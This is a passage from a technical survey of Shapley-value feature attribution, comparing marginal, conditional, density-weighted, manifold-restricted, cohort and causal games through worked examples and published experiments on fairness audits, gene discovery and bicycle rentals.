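Frye and colleagues tested the objection on synthetic data, where they knew what made each outlier an outlier. Each dataset had 10,000 points with 20 features. For each point, a hidden variable z was 0 or 1 with equal probability. In a normal point, all 20 features were noisy readings of z. One point in a hundred was an outlier, whose first five features were readings of the opposite value. The researchers trained an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector made of random trees, and it classified every point correctly.

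An explanation counted as wrong if the first five features did not receive the five largest attributions. With very little noise, the marginal game's explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers. At the highest noise level, they were wrong for two thirds. The conditional game had a far lower error rate at every noise level. The distribution that generated the data was known, so both games could be computed without estimating it.

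The marginal game failed because it creates its own outliers. About half of the reference points have the other value of z. If a coalition contains some normal features near 1 and the absent features come from a point with z = 0, the detector treats the mixture as abnormal, even if the coalition contains none of the five faulty features.

This is better evidence than the tests by Janzing and colleagues, because neither game gives the right answer by definition. It still assumes that the correct explanation is the reason the point is an outlier. The forest's perfect accuracy doesn't establish that it detects outliers for that reason, and its outputs for mixed points are part of how it works. But someone investigating a suspicious transaction usually wants to know what is odd about it, and for that purpose the marginal explanations were wrong.

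Another, less convincing example from Frye and colleagues has two yes-or-no features, which one can think of as disease severity and treatment intensity, and a label for whether the patient died. Severe cases get more treatment, so intensive treatment goes with more deaths, although it slightly lowers the risk at any given severity. Frye and colleagues averaged each feature's attribution for the true outcome over all patients and read the result as the feature's share of the model's accuracy. Treatment had a negative share in the marginal game, as if it made the model worse, while both features had positive shares in the conditional game. They also found a large negative marginal share on real abalone data, where four weights and three lengths are closely correlated.

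The negative number is a misleading measure of what treatment contributes to accuracy, but it has a sensible cause. The model predicts a lower risk for patients who get more treatment, and many of those patients die because they were already very ill. A doctor who asked how the model uses treatment would correctly learn from the marginal game that more treatment lowers the predicted risk.

### Concealed dependence on a sensitive feature

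The dispute matters most in practice in audits for discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records of about 49,000 people to predict whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared it with a second network that had the same accuracy and made the same prediction for over 98.5% of people, but hardly responded to the sex entered in the record. Averaged over the data, the marginal attribution of sex was substantial for the first network and zero for the second, while the conditional attributions were similar for both.

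A marginal attribution of zero for sex doesn't show that a model treats men and women alike. The model can reproduce a bias without using sex directly if other features carry the same information. Kumar and colleagues cite further work in which models discriminated against real people while their marginal explanations looked fair.

Frye and colleagues call the marginal result problematic, although it accurately shows that the second network does not use the sex field. An auditor might mistake this for evidence of equal treatment. The conditional game has the opposite weakness. In the hiring example, it gives being male some credit for the model that hires every good lifter, because all the good lifters are men. This attribution does not show whether lifting ability is a legitimate job requirement or a stand-in for sex. A conditional attribution for a sensitive feature is therefore a reason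 to investigate further, but it does not prove discrimination.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* mistakenly describes the method of Frye and colleagues as computing the interventional quantity, restricted to realistic completions of a coalition. As they define it, the method uses the ordinary conditional game. The difference matters here because the conditional game credits sex in the second network only by giving up the rule that unused features receive zero credit.

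### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right game depends on what one wants to understand. They favor the marginal game, which is "true to the model", for understanding a particular model, and the conditional game, which is "true to the data", for understanding the part of the world that the data describe. They support this with three experiments on linear models.

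One paper illustrates the difference with a model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, fitted to data from a US health survey of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, and the marginal game gave it no credit. When it was included as a player in the conditional game, it received credit because it correlates with the other features, whose attributions became smaller. According to the paper, this could help detect a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature that developers left out, though a simple check of correlations could do so too.

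The second experiment represents the case where the model itself matters. It used a logistic regression trained on loans from LendingClub to predict default. Each applicant's features were ranked by their attributions in each game, then reset to their average values one at a time in ranked order, up to ten features. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

As with the linear tests by Janzing and colleagues, the outcome was certain in advance. The log odds of default in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so resetting feature i to its mean lowers them by its marginal attribution, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its coefficient and μᵢ its mean. No other ranking can therefore lower the log odds faster than ranking by marginal attribution. Chen and colleagues explain the result in much the same way. It fairly illustrates what the marginal game measures,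 but it adds no independent evidence.

It also doesn't show that marginal attributions are generally good advice for applicants. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one standard normal input x and output 2 − (x − 1)². At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the input gets an attribution of +2. A person with this input might conclude that increasing x would raise the output further, but the output is already at its maximum.

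In the third experiment, on scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response equal to the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a Lasso regression, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. They ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions. At every cutoff, the conditional ranking contained more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking.

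This simulation set which genes matter independently of both games, so the conditional game could have done worse. It did better because the Lasso often drops a gene that matters and keeps a correlated one. The marginal game then gives the dropped gene no credit, while the conditional game gives it some. Crediting a feature that the model doesn't use is therefore an advantage for a biologist deciding which genes to test next.

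Chen and colleagues got a similar advantage while keeping the marginal game by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which also penalises the squares of the coefficients and so spreads weight across correlated genes. The marginal game found more of the true genes with the Elastic Net than with the Lasso, and did about as well as the conditional game had with the Lasso. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

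This result is awkward for the conditional game, because discovery is supposed to be its strongest use. Someone who wants to learn about the world can often choose a more suitable model, but an auditor has to explain the model the bank already uses. The result comes from linear models with a linear simulated response, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other models.

Learning about the world from one model is risky in any case. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) took the ten most accurate models for each of 81 datasets and ranked each model's features by SHAP. In one example, the same feature ranked anywhere from first to eleventh out of 20 across models with almost identical accuracy. The conditional game removes such differences only if the models give the same outputs, and equally accurate models can make different mistakes.

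Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at a US financial company, also recommend choosing the game by application. They suggest the conditional game for science and the marginal game where someone must explain the model. US lenders often must, because rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require them to tell rejected applicants which attributes contributed to the decision.

### Are both games defective?

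Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two games a "catch-22". The conditional game needs a separate distribution for each of the 2ᵈ subsets of d features, which requires a great deal of modelling beyond the model being explained. Its results also change when someone adds a redundant feature. Suppose a model has features A and B, and C is an exact copy of B. With A and B as the only players, half the weight in A's attribution goes to what A adds when B is already known. If C is also a player, the fraction is two thirds. Two auditors of effectively the same model could therefore report different numbers if only one of them included C as a player.

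The marginal game avoids these problems, but it involves setting some features of a real case by hand and running the model outside the data it learned from, which Kumar and colleagues consider "inherently misleading". They conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance.

Chen and colleagues reply that having two games is not a critical flaw, because each is meaningful in its proper context. This answers part of the criticism, since two quantities that measure different things can differ without contradiction, and a user with a clear purpose has a reason to choose one.

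The reply does not fix the defects of either game. A bank explaining its own model has good reason to choose the marginal game, but in Rozenfeld's example the result would still depend on the model's outputs for customers who could not exist. A biologist who chooses the conditional game still has to estimate the conditional averages and decide which genes to include. Chen and colleagues accept that independent features are the best case, and suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors. That would remove the conflict, but they leave it to future work.

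Kumar and colleagues are right that neither game works as a general measure of importance. The games may still be useful for narrower questions, and Kumar and colleagues themselves allow that the values have a clear interpretation in some narrow settings.

### Facts and questions

Some of the disagreements are about facts. Anyone with access to a model can check whether changing one input alone ever changes its output. Simulations can show which ranking recovers the genes that matter, or how large the errors in the conditional averages are. The people who collect the data can often say whether a mixed input might one day occur.

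In the example of f = x₁ and g = x₂, the two games give different attributions even though everyone agrees about every output and every probability. Whether an unused feature should get credit depends on whether one wants to know how the model computes its output or what one can infer about that output from the features.

Several papers blur the distinction between the information in the features and how the model uses them. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for the conditional game, warns that ignoring dependence is known to mislead when features are highly dependent. That is true for conclusions about the information in the features, but for a linear model the marginal attributions describe the function exactly, whatever the dependence. Gnasso writes that the choice of game is "not a settled matter" and that the games have different targets, but also describes the conditional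 result as a valid statement of how the model uses its features. Gnasso's own simulation contradicts this description, because a feature the model does not use has a clearly positive conditional importance.

The word "irrelevant" causes similar confusion. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) criticises Shapley values for giving credit to irrelevant features, which it defines as features that appear in none of the minimal rules that explain a particular prediction. The model may well use such features for other inputs.

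Asking people which explanations they prefer doesn't settle the question either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to the version of the marginal game that draws each absent feature separately, but that version also produces the most unrealistic inputs.

Even a well-chosen game may not answer the question someone had in mind. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, interventional Shapley values show how the prediction would change if one forced a feature to its baseline value. For the stricter hiring model, with a woman who doesn't lift well as the reference, changing only the sex of the man who lifts well changes the output from 1 to 0, but his sex gets an attribution of ½. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the effect of changing one input is one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages. Anyone who wants that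 effect can find it by running the model twice.

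## Games that stay close to the data

Several researchers have tried to design a game that avoids both running the model on impossible inputs and crediting features the model doesn't use. The earlier example of two features that are always equal shows that no game can always avoid both if the attributions must add up to the difference being explained.

In that example, f = x₁ and both features are 1 with probability ½. At the input (1,1), the marginal game assigns ½ to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while the conditional game assigns ¼ to each.

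### Weighting outputs by density

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, start from the baseline game and multiply each output by how common its input is. If r is the reference input and p is the density of the data (or the probability, for discrete features), then

v(S) = f(z) × p(z), where z takes its values from x on the features in S and from r on all the others

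An impossible input has density zero, so the model's output there no longer matters. They call the result Joint Baseline Shapley and derive it from seven conditions. Shapley's axioms concern how to divide v, but these conditions concern v itself:

- Linearity: v(S) is linear in f when p is fixed, and linear in p when f is fixed.
- Symmetry: if f, p, x and r all treat two features alike, adding either one to a coalition gives the same value.
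- Dummy: if neither f nor p depends on a feature, adding it to a coalition changes nothing.
- Null: v(∅) depends only on f(r) and p(r).
- Efficiency: v(N) − v(∅) = f(x)p(x) − f(r)p(r).
- Set relevance: v(S) depends only on f and p at inputs that match x on S.
- Robustness: if two models' outputs never differ by more than ε/p(z) at any input z, their values v(S) never differ by more than a constant times ε.

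For any coalition S, we can replace f and p with versions that hold the features in S at their explained values. By set relevance, this doesn't change v(S). The new functions don't depend on the features in S, so v(S) equals v(∅) by the dummy condition. By the null condition, v(∅) depends only on the new functions' values at r, which are f(z) and p(z). Linearity then makes v(S) a constant times f(z)p(z), and efficiency sets the constant to 1. The proof doesn't use symmetry or robustness.

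Linearity in p, efficiency and robustness are the conditions to question. They are the three that tie v(S) to the size of the density, and it isn't obvious why an explanation should double when a density doubles. Without all three, the same argument would allow f(z) × h(p(z)) for any function h, including one that is 1 for possible inputs and 0 for impossible ones.

In the hiring example, take (0,0), a woman who doesn't lift well, as the reference. For the model that hires every man, v(∅) = 0 × 0.1 = 0, v({M}) = 1 × 0.4, v({L}) = 0 × 0 = 0 and v({M,L}) = 1 × 0.5. Then

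φ(M) = ½ [0.4 − 0] + ½ [0.5 − 0] = 0.45

φ(L) = ½ [0 − 0] + ½ [0.5 − 0.4] = 0.05

Lifting gets credit because men who lift well are slightly more common than men who don't. The other two models, which differ only on the impossible applicant, both get ¼ for each feature, as intended. When the two features are equal, the game also gives ¼ to each, so it credits the unused feature, as the conditional game does.

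The larger problem is that the game explains f × p, not f. If a model hires everyone, no feature affects its output, but the same calculation gives a credit of 0.4 to being male. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* gives a starker example, f = exp(x₁²/2) with two independent standard normal features. Multiplying f by the density cancels x₁, so the game gives all the credit to x₂, which the model doesn't use.

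The dummy condition does little to ensure that features the model ignores get zero attribution, because it applies only when the density ignores the feature too. A yes-or-no feature meets this requirement only if it is independent of the others and equals 1 exactly half the time. In a simulation by Yeh and colleagues, the model is f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, the three features are independent and standard normal, and the explained input is (3, −3, 10). They report that the game gives the unused x₃ low importance, but their score counts any negative attribution as ideal. With the true density and the mean as the reference, x₃ gets a negative attribution about twice the size of each of the others, because every input with x₃ = 10 is extremely rare. The marginal and conditional games would both give x₃ zero if computed exactly.

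### What the robustness condition buys

Yeh and colleagues want explanations that nobody can manipulate by changing the model where data are scarce. They prove that neither the baseline game nor the conditional game meets their robustness condition. In their counterexample for the conditional game, the explained input has a very rare value of x₂, and someone adds a constant C to the model's output whenever x₂ has that value. The game's value for {2} then changes by C, however rare that x₂ is.

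But the prediction being explained has also changed by C, so the explanation should change. At a rare input, f(x) can change a lot while the condition allows v(N) to change only slightly. So a game that satisfies the condition at every input cannot have v(N) = f(x).

The condition does help against tampering elsewhere. Yeh and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict high incomes, with a deliberate dependence on sex. They then fine-tuned it to reverse that dependence for inputs away from the data, while keeping the same prediction for over 99% of test cases. The average attribution to sex over 100 people became negative in the baseline and marginal games and fell by more than half in the conditional game. It fell only slightly in the joint baseline game. For one of the two conditional estimates, they altered the surrogate model used to compute it instead of the network, so that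 result shows only that someone can tamper with an estimator.

One experiment measured how quickly the score fell as pixels were removed in order of attribution from photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. A smaller area under the score curve means a faster fall.

| Score | Joint baseline | Baseline | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output times density | 0.207 | 0.270 | 0.348 |
| Output alone | 0.549 | 0.504 | 0.556 |

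The joint baseline game did best on the product it divides, and the ordinary baseline game did best on the model's output.

This game also requires choosing how to estimate the density. Yeh and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish real inputs from mixed ones and convert its probability c into a relative density, c/(1 − c). This took 74 seconds on the photographs, compared with 2,976 for a conditional surrogate. They keep c between 0.01 and 0.99 for numerical stability, but the density can still vary by a factor of nearly 10,000. The density multiplies the model's output, so any error in the estimate directly affects the attributions.

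### Restricting the average to plausible inputs

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* leaves the outputs alone and uses the density only to decide which inputs count. For a region Z of plausible inputs that contains x, the game, called ManifoldShap, is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z ]

If setting one feature doesn't affect the others, one can compute this by drawing the absent features as in the marginal game, discarding every mixed input that falls outside Z, and averaging the model's outputs for the rest. Z can be the set of inputs whose density exceeds a threshold, the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the data, or the set of inputs that a trained classifier labels as realistic.

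This game preserves linearity, and its attributions still add up to f(x) minus the average output over the data inside Z. Changes to the model outside Z do not affect the attributions. No other distribution that gives this protection is closer to the marginal game's distribution in total variation, a standard measure of the distance between distributions.

Model-level symmetry holds only if the density and the region Z are also symmetric in the two features. An unused feature is guaranteed zero attribution only if Z is a box, meaning that the allowed values of each feature don't depend on the others, and the box includes every value of the unused feature. But a box that contains two inputs also contains every input that combines feature values from them, so it cannot exclude the impossible combinations that motivated the method.

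When the two features are always equal, Z contains only (0,0) and (1,1). Once either feature is present, the only remaining input is (1,1), so the game gives each feature ¼. For the hiring example, let Z contain the three kinds of applicant that exist. Credit for being male again comes first.

| Game | Male-only model | Model that needs both | Model that hires every good lifter |
|---|---|---|---|
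| Marginal | 0.10 and 0 | 0.05 and 0.45 | 0 and 0.50 |
| Conditional | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.028 and 0.472 | 0.028 and 0.472 |
| ManifoldShap | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0 and 0.50 | 0 and 0.50 |
| Joint baseline, reference (0,0) | 0.45 and 0.05 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

ManifoldShap matches the conditional game for the male-only model and the marginal game for the model that hires every good lifter. In the latter case, it correctly gives no credit to sex, which the model doesn't use. It must then also give no credit to sex under the stricter model, even though that model does use it.

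Now suppose we shrink Z to leave out the rarest tenth of applicants, which removes all the women. The male-only model outputs 1 for every remaining applicant, so both attributions are zero. An auditor could miss the discrimination entirely because of this threshold, which looks like a technical setting.

The paper's simulations show milder versions of this sensitivity. In one, the model is f = x₁, and x₂ follows a noisy sine wave in x₁. As Z shrank from all of the data to 85%, the attributions to x₂, which the model doesn't use, spread out but stayed closer to zero than the conditional attributions. At 80%, the attributions to x₂ were no longer centred on zero.

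When the features were normally distributed with correlation 0.85 and the region Z contained 99.9% of the data, ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first at 4% of 500 points. The conditional game did so at more than 30% of points, and a version of the joint baseline game that averages over many references did so at about 20%. After the model was changed outside the data region, ManifoldShap's rate rose to about 10%, still the lowest of the four games tested. In theory, it should not have risen if Z was exactly the region where the model was unchanged. At a correlation of 0.99, ManifoldShap behaved much like the conditional game.

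Density errors matter less for ManifoldShap, because the density only determines which inputs count as on the data manifold. With 50 features, ManifoldShap ranked the right feature first at 79–80% of points using three density estimates of very different quality, and at 81% using the true density. The joint baseline game did so at 10–18% of points with the estimates and 13% with the true density. Most of its failures therefore had a cause other than density errors, although the paper presents its results with the estimates as evidence that the game is sensitive to those errors.

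The paper also tested a classifier built to hide its use of race, using records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The classifier used only race inside Z and, outside Z, only made-up columns that were correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked a made-up column first, while in the other games those columns came first more often than race. However, ManifoldShap used the same region as the attack, whereas a real auditor would have to guess where the model's behaviour changes.

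### Comparing with similar inputs

Another approach keeps the marginal game but gives more weight to references near the explained input x. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) weights each reference by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from x and the bandwidth σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A very wide neighbourhood gives the ordinary marginal game, while a very narrow one shrinks all attributions to zero because it leaves hardly any difference between x and the references to explain.

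Giving nearby references more weight reduces unrealistic mixtures but doesn't eliminate them. With two equal features, the game still combines (1,1) with (0,0) and runs the model on (1,0). Ghalebikesabi and colleagues write that a marginal version keeps the marginal game's properties when the bandwidth is small enough, but their formula measures distance only on the absent features, so the weights change with the coalition. Suppose a mismatch on one feature halves a reference's weight and a mismatch on two quarters it. Then v(∅) = 0.8, v({2}) = 0.67 and v({1}) = v({1,2}) = 1, which gives 0.27 to x₁ and −0.07 to x₂, which the model doesn't use. Measuring distance on all features for every coalition would fix this and give 0.2 and 0, because the game would again be an average of baseline games.

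Changing the bandwidth can reverse an attribution's sign. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a model's prediction of daily bicycle rentals for a hot day. Temperature raised the prediction relative to all days but lowered it relative to similar days. The data weakly support this reversal, since the correlation between temperature and rentals was 0.47 overall and −0.08 among days about as hot. Both attributions are reasonable, as the first explains why this day differs from a typical day and the second why it differs from other hot days.

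They recommend plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths, which doesn't require running the model again because only the weights change. They also warn that ordinary distances can be misleading when there are many features.

### Using only real rows

The cohort game never runs the model on a new input. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, define v(S) as the average output over the rows of the dataset that are similar to x on every feature in S. If "similar" means identical, this is the conditional game computed from exact matches, so two equal features get ¼ each. For continuous features, someone has to choose how close two values must be to count as similar.

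The definition of similarity can determine how the features rank. Suppose f = x₁, the two features are always equal and uniform between 0 and 1, and the explained input is (1,1). If values within 0.1 of the input's count as similar for both features, each feature gets 0.225. If the threshold is 0.5 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, then x₁ gets 0.125 and x₂, which the model doesn't use, gets 0.325, because matching on x₂ narrows the cohort more. Mase and colleagues accept that the results depend on the similarity measure, and suggest that subject experts choose it.

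The cohort and baseline games gave different explanations of a model's predictions of house prices around Boston. For one district with a predicted price of 28.38, the baseline game ranked crime as the most important feature. This was largely because the model predicted 14.17 for an input that mixed the district's values with baseline values and was unlike any real district. The cohort game ranked crime among the least important features. The model hardly used the share of land zoned for large lots, but the cohort game gave it substantial credit because districts with large lots have fewer poor residents.

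In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) argue that giving credit to variables a model does not use is essential for studying fairness. Their example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Race is not one of its inputs, and outsiders cannot run the model, but the cohort game needs only its predictions. Among 5,278 Black and White defendants, the game credited race with raising the predicted risk of every Black defendant and lowering that of every White one.

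They also explained the prediction errors (the actual outcome minus the predicted one). The average attribution of race was −0.036 for Black defendants and 0.054 for White defendants, so COMPAS overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for White defendants. These figures almost exactly match the average errors for each group, −0.035 and 0.054, so the Shapley calculation added little at the group level. It does give a separate figure for each defendant, but that figure describes people with similar recorded features and cannot show how COMPAS reached its score. Mase and colleagues think the data are probably inadequate for judging the true merits of COMPAS.

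## Games that use causal knowledge

Two features can be correlated because the first affects the second, the second affects the first, or something else affects both. The games described so far give the same attributions in all three cases, since they use only the model and the data. Several researchers have proposed adding a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to every feature it directly affects.

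### Two kinds of intervention

Entering "good lifter" in the moving company's form changes only one of the model's inputs. This is the kind of intervention Janzing and colleagues had in mind. If an applicant takes up weightlifting instead, other things about them, such as body weight, may change too, and a model that uses those features would receive the new values.

Changing a model's input can have a very different effect from changing the real quantity it represents. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give the example of predicting drownings from ice cream sales. Entering a higher sales figure raises the prediction, but selling more ice cream doesn't cause more drownings. They prove that changing one input at a time identifies only direct causes of the real outcome if the model has learned the outcome's probabilities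 exactly, no relevant variable is missing, and no feature is an effect of the outcome. If the weather is missing, ice cream sales can act as a proxy for it. Even when the conditions hold, the test misses indirect causes, such as a season that affects drownings only through the temperature.

### The causal game

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define a game based on interventions in the world:

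v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Janzing and colleagues wrote the same formula, but their "do" sets model inputs. Here it sets the features themselves, so anything they affect responds. If the graph has no loops and no hidden common causes, one can estimate v(S) by going through the features in causal order, causes before effects:

1. If the feature is in S, set it to its explained value.
2. Otherwise, draw it from its distribution given the values that its direct causes have just received.
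3. Once every feature has a value, run the model. Repeat many times and average the outputs.

In the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₂, with correlation 0.8 and explained input (1,1), only v({1}) differs between games. If X₁ causes X₂, setting X₁ to 1 raises the expected value of X₂ to 0.8. Then v({1}) = 0.8, and the attributions are 0.4 and 0.6. If X₂ causes X₁, or a third variable causes both, setting X₁ leaves the expected value of X₂ at 0. Then v({1}) = 0, and the attributions are 0 and 1.

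When X₁ causes X₂, these attributions match those of the conditional game, but only because the model does not use x₁. For f = x₁ + x₂ at the same input, the marginal and conditional games both give each feature 1. The causal game gives 1.4 to x₁ and 0.6 to x₂, because X₁ affects X₂ but X₂ does not affect X₁.

Heskes and colleagues also split each marginal contribution in two. When feature i joins a coalition, the direct effect is the change in the average output from giving the model the value xᵢ while the absent features keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is any further change when the absent features respond to the intervention. For f = x₁ + x₂, the 1.4 for x₁ is a direct effect of 1 plus an indirect effect of 0.4. For f = x₂, the 0.4 for x₁ is all indirect. An unused feature always has a direct effect of zero, so an auditor can use the split to check whether the model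 uses a feature that receives credit.

The causal game can still run the model on inputs unlike the data. Setting an effect doesn't change its cause, so if X₁ causes X₂, the coalition {2} pairs x₂ = 1 with every possible value of x₁, even if the pair is rare in the data.

### Changing which joining orders count

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional game and change how the credit is divided. They give each joining order π a weight w(π), with weights that add up to 1:

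φᵢ = Σ over all orders π of w(π) × [ v(players before i, and i) − v(players before i) ]

Weighting all feature orders equally gives the ordinary Shapley value. The main alternative counts only the orders in which known causes join before their effects. If X₁ causes X₂ in the linear example, X₁ must join first, so x₁ gets 0.8 and x₂ gets 0.2.

This rule keeps efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom but gives up symmetry. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry can hide causal relationships. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information, and symmetry requires them to share the credit even if we would rather give it all to the cause. Frye and colleagues also state that only asymmetric values satisfy the other three axioms. This claim needs a further condition to rule out negative weights, since weights of 2 and −1 on the two orders of a two-player game also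 satisfy them.

The table compares the methods for f = x₂ at (1,1). The attribution of x₁ comes first.

| How the features are related | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| X₂ causes X₁ | 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| A third variable causes both | 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
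| Each affects the other | 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 |

Heskes and colleagues object to the asymmetric result in the third row. Neither feature comes before the other, so both orders count and x₁ gets 0.4, although setting X₁ would not change the prediction. Restricting the orders in the causal game instead of the conditional one would fix this, giving x₁ 0 and the other feature 1.

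The first row is harder to judge because no additive explanation can report both features' effects in full. Setting X₁ alone raises the expected output by 0.8 and setting X₂ alone raises it by 1, but the attributions must add up to 1. The asymmetric value gives X₁ its whole effect and leaves the remainder to X₂, while the causal game averages over the two orders. Heskes and colleagues cite psychological work that supports each approach. People may weigh several scenarios when judging causes, but they tend to blame the root cause in a chain of events over time.

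Asymmetric Shapley values can also change when a causal arrow with no effect is added. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two independent yes-or-no features differ and 0 otherwise, and each feature is equally likely to be yes or no. When the output is 1, each feature gets ¼. Adding an arrow with zero strength from the first feature to the second leaves the causal Shapley values the same, but the asymmetric values become 0 for the first feature and ½ for the second.

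### What restricted orders can reveal

Frye and colleagues tried their method on census data, with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3% of the accuracy, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours. The underlying game is still the conditional one, so sex would get the same credit even if its correlation with marital status came from how the survey selected people.

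For fairness audits, they reverse the order. In two simulated datasets of university admissions, men got in more often than women. In the first, this was only because more women applied to the competitive department. In the second, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. Placing department before gender shows what gender adds once we know the department. With this order, gender's attribution was zero for the first dataset and positive for the second, whereas its ordinary Shapley values were nonzero for both. The test assumes that choice of department is a fair influence on admission, which someone has to decide beforehand.

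The order is least controversial when the features are successive measurements. For one-second brain recordings with 178 time steps, asymmetric Shapley values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, so later steps added little to the prediction of a seizure. The sum of the values over the first t steps closely matched the accuracy of a separate model trained on only those steps.

### Two days at 13 degrees

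Heskes and colleagues have the user sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order, which doesn't require a complete causal graph. The user also states whether any remaining correlation within each group comes from hidden common causes or from mutual influence. Setting one feature changes the others in its group only if the correlation comes from mutual influence, in which case they respond as they would in the conditional game. The *shapr* package computes both causal and asymmetric values from this kind of input.

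Their main example is a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. The causal order starts with the long-term trend, followed by two variables for the time of year and then four weather variables. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012. Both days were about 13°C, which is cool for October and warm for December, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, respectively.

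The marginal game explained both days in nearly the same way, almost entirely by temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the time of year. The causal game gave weight to both temperature and time of year, and it explained the two days differently.

The linear example shows why if X₁ is the season and X₂ is the temperature, with X₁ causing X₂. Suppose two days have average temperature (x₂ = 0), one in the cold season (x₁ = −1) and one in the warm season (x₁ = 1). The marginal attributions are zero on both days. The causal game attributes 0.4x₁ to the season and −0.4x₁ to the temperature. On the cold-season day, the season therefore lowers the prediction by 0.4 and the unusually mild temperature raises it by 0.4. On the warm-season day, the signs are reversed.

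This is a more natural explanation of the two days, but the evidence for that is intuition, and Heskes and colleagues call for user studies. Their game also includes dates that don't exist. They represent the time of year by a cosine and a sine, which together identify a date, but they assumed that a hidden common cause links the two, so setting the cosine leaves the sine free to vary.

### When the graph is known but its equations are not

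In 2022 Yonghan Jung and colleagues proposed do-Shapley values, which use the real outcome Y in place of the model's output:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Replacing Y with f(X) gives the causal game. Estimating these values used to require a separate formula for each coalition, and the number of coalitions grows exponentially with the number of features. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph in which age affects education, both affect seniority, and education and seniority affect salary. To find the effect of setting education, one estimates the average salary at that level of education for each age, then averages over the ages of the whole population.

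Parafita and colleagues replace all these formulas with one trained simulator, which computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise, using a separate function for each variable. To estimate v(S), they override the functions for the features in S and run the simulator many times. If the graph and the data together determine the effect of an intervention, any simulator that follows the graph and reproduces the data distribution gives the right answer, even if its functions aren't the true ones. Hidden common causes can make an effect impossible to determine, and then two simulators that both meet these conditions may give different answers. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that checking the effect of setting each feature alone is enough to tell whether the effects of setting every combination of features can be determined.

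The salary example has simple equations for yes-or-no variables, so we can calculate the attributions exactly. An older, educated, senior employee has a 0.90 probability of a high salary, compared with an average of 0.39.

| Game | Age | Education | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Conditional | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Causal | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The marginal game gives age no credit because age affects salary only through education and seniority. Seniority gets less credit in the causal game than in the conditional one because learning that someone is senior suggests that they are educated, but promoting them doesn't change their education.

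In tests on simulated data with known answers, simulators that fitted the data better also gave more accurate attributions, and a linear simulator did poorly. These tests used the correct causal graph.

The graph can also reduce computation. If A affects the outcome only through B, then v({A,B}) = v({B}), because setting B blocks the influence of A. Witter and colleagues use such equalities to compute exact Shapley values in time proportional to the number of coalitions that remain distinct. But when a model takes every feature as a direct input, setting one feature does not block another's influence, so all 2ⁿ coalitions remain distinct. The saving is therefore smallest for the task most users have in mind, which is explaining a model that uses all its features.

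### Giving credit to arrows

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids choosing between direct and indirect effects by giving credit to the arrows of the causal graph. Once switched on, an arrow carries its source's value to its target. Until then, the target receives the source's reference value. The method switches on the arrows in many orders, and each arrow's credit is the average change in output when it is switched on.

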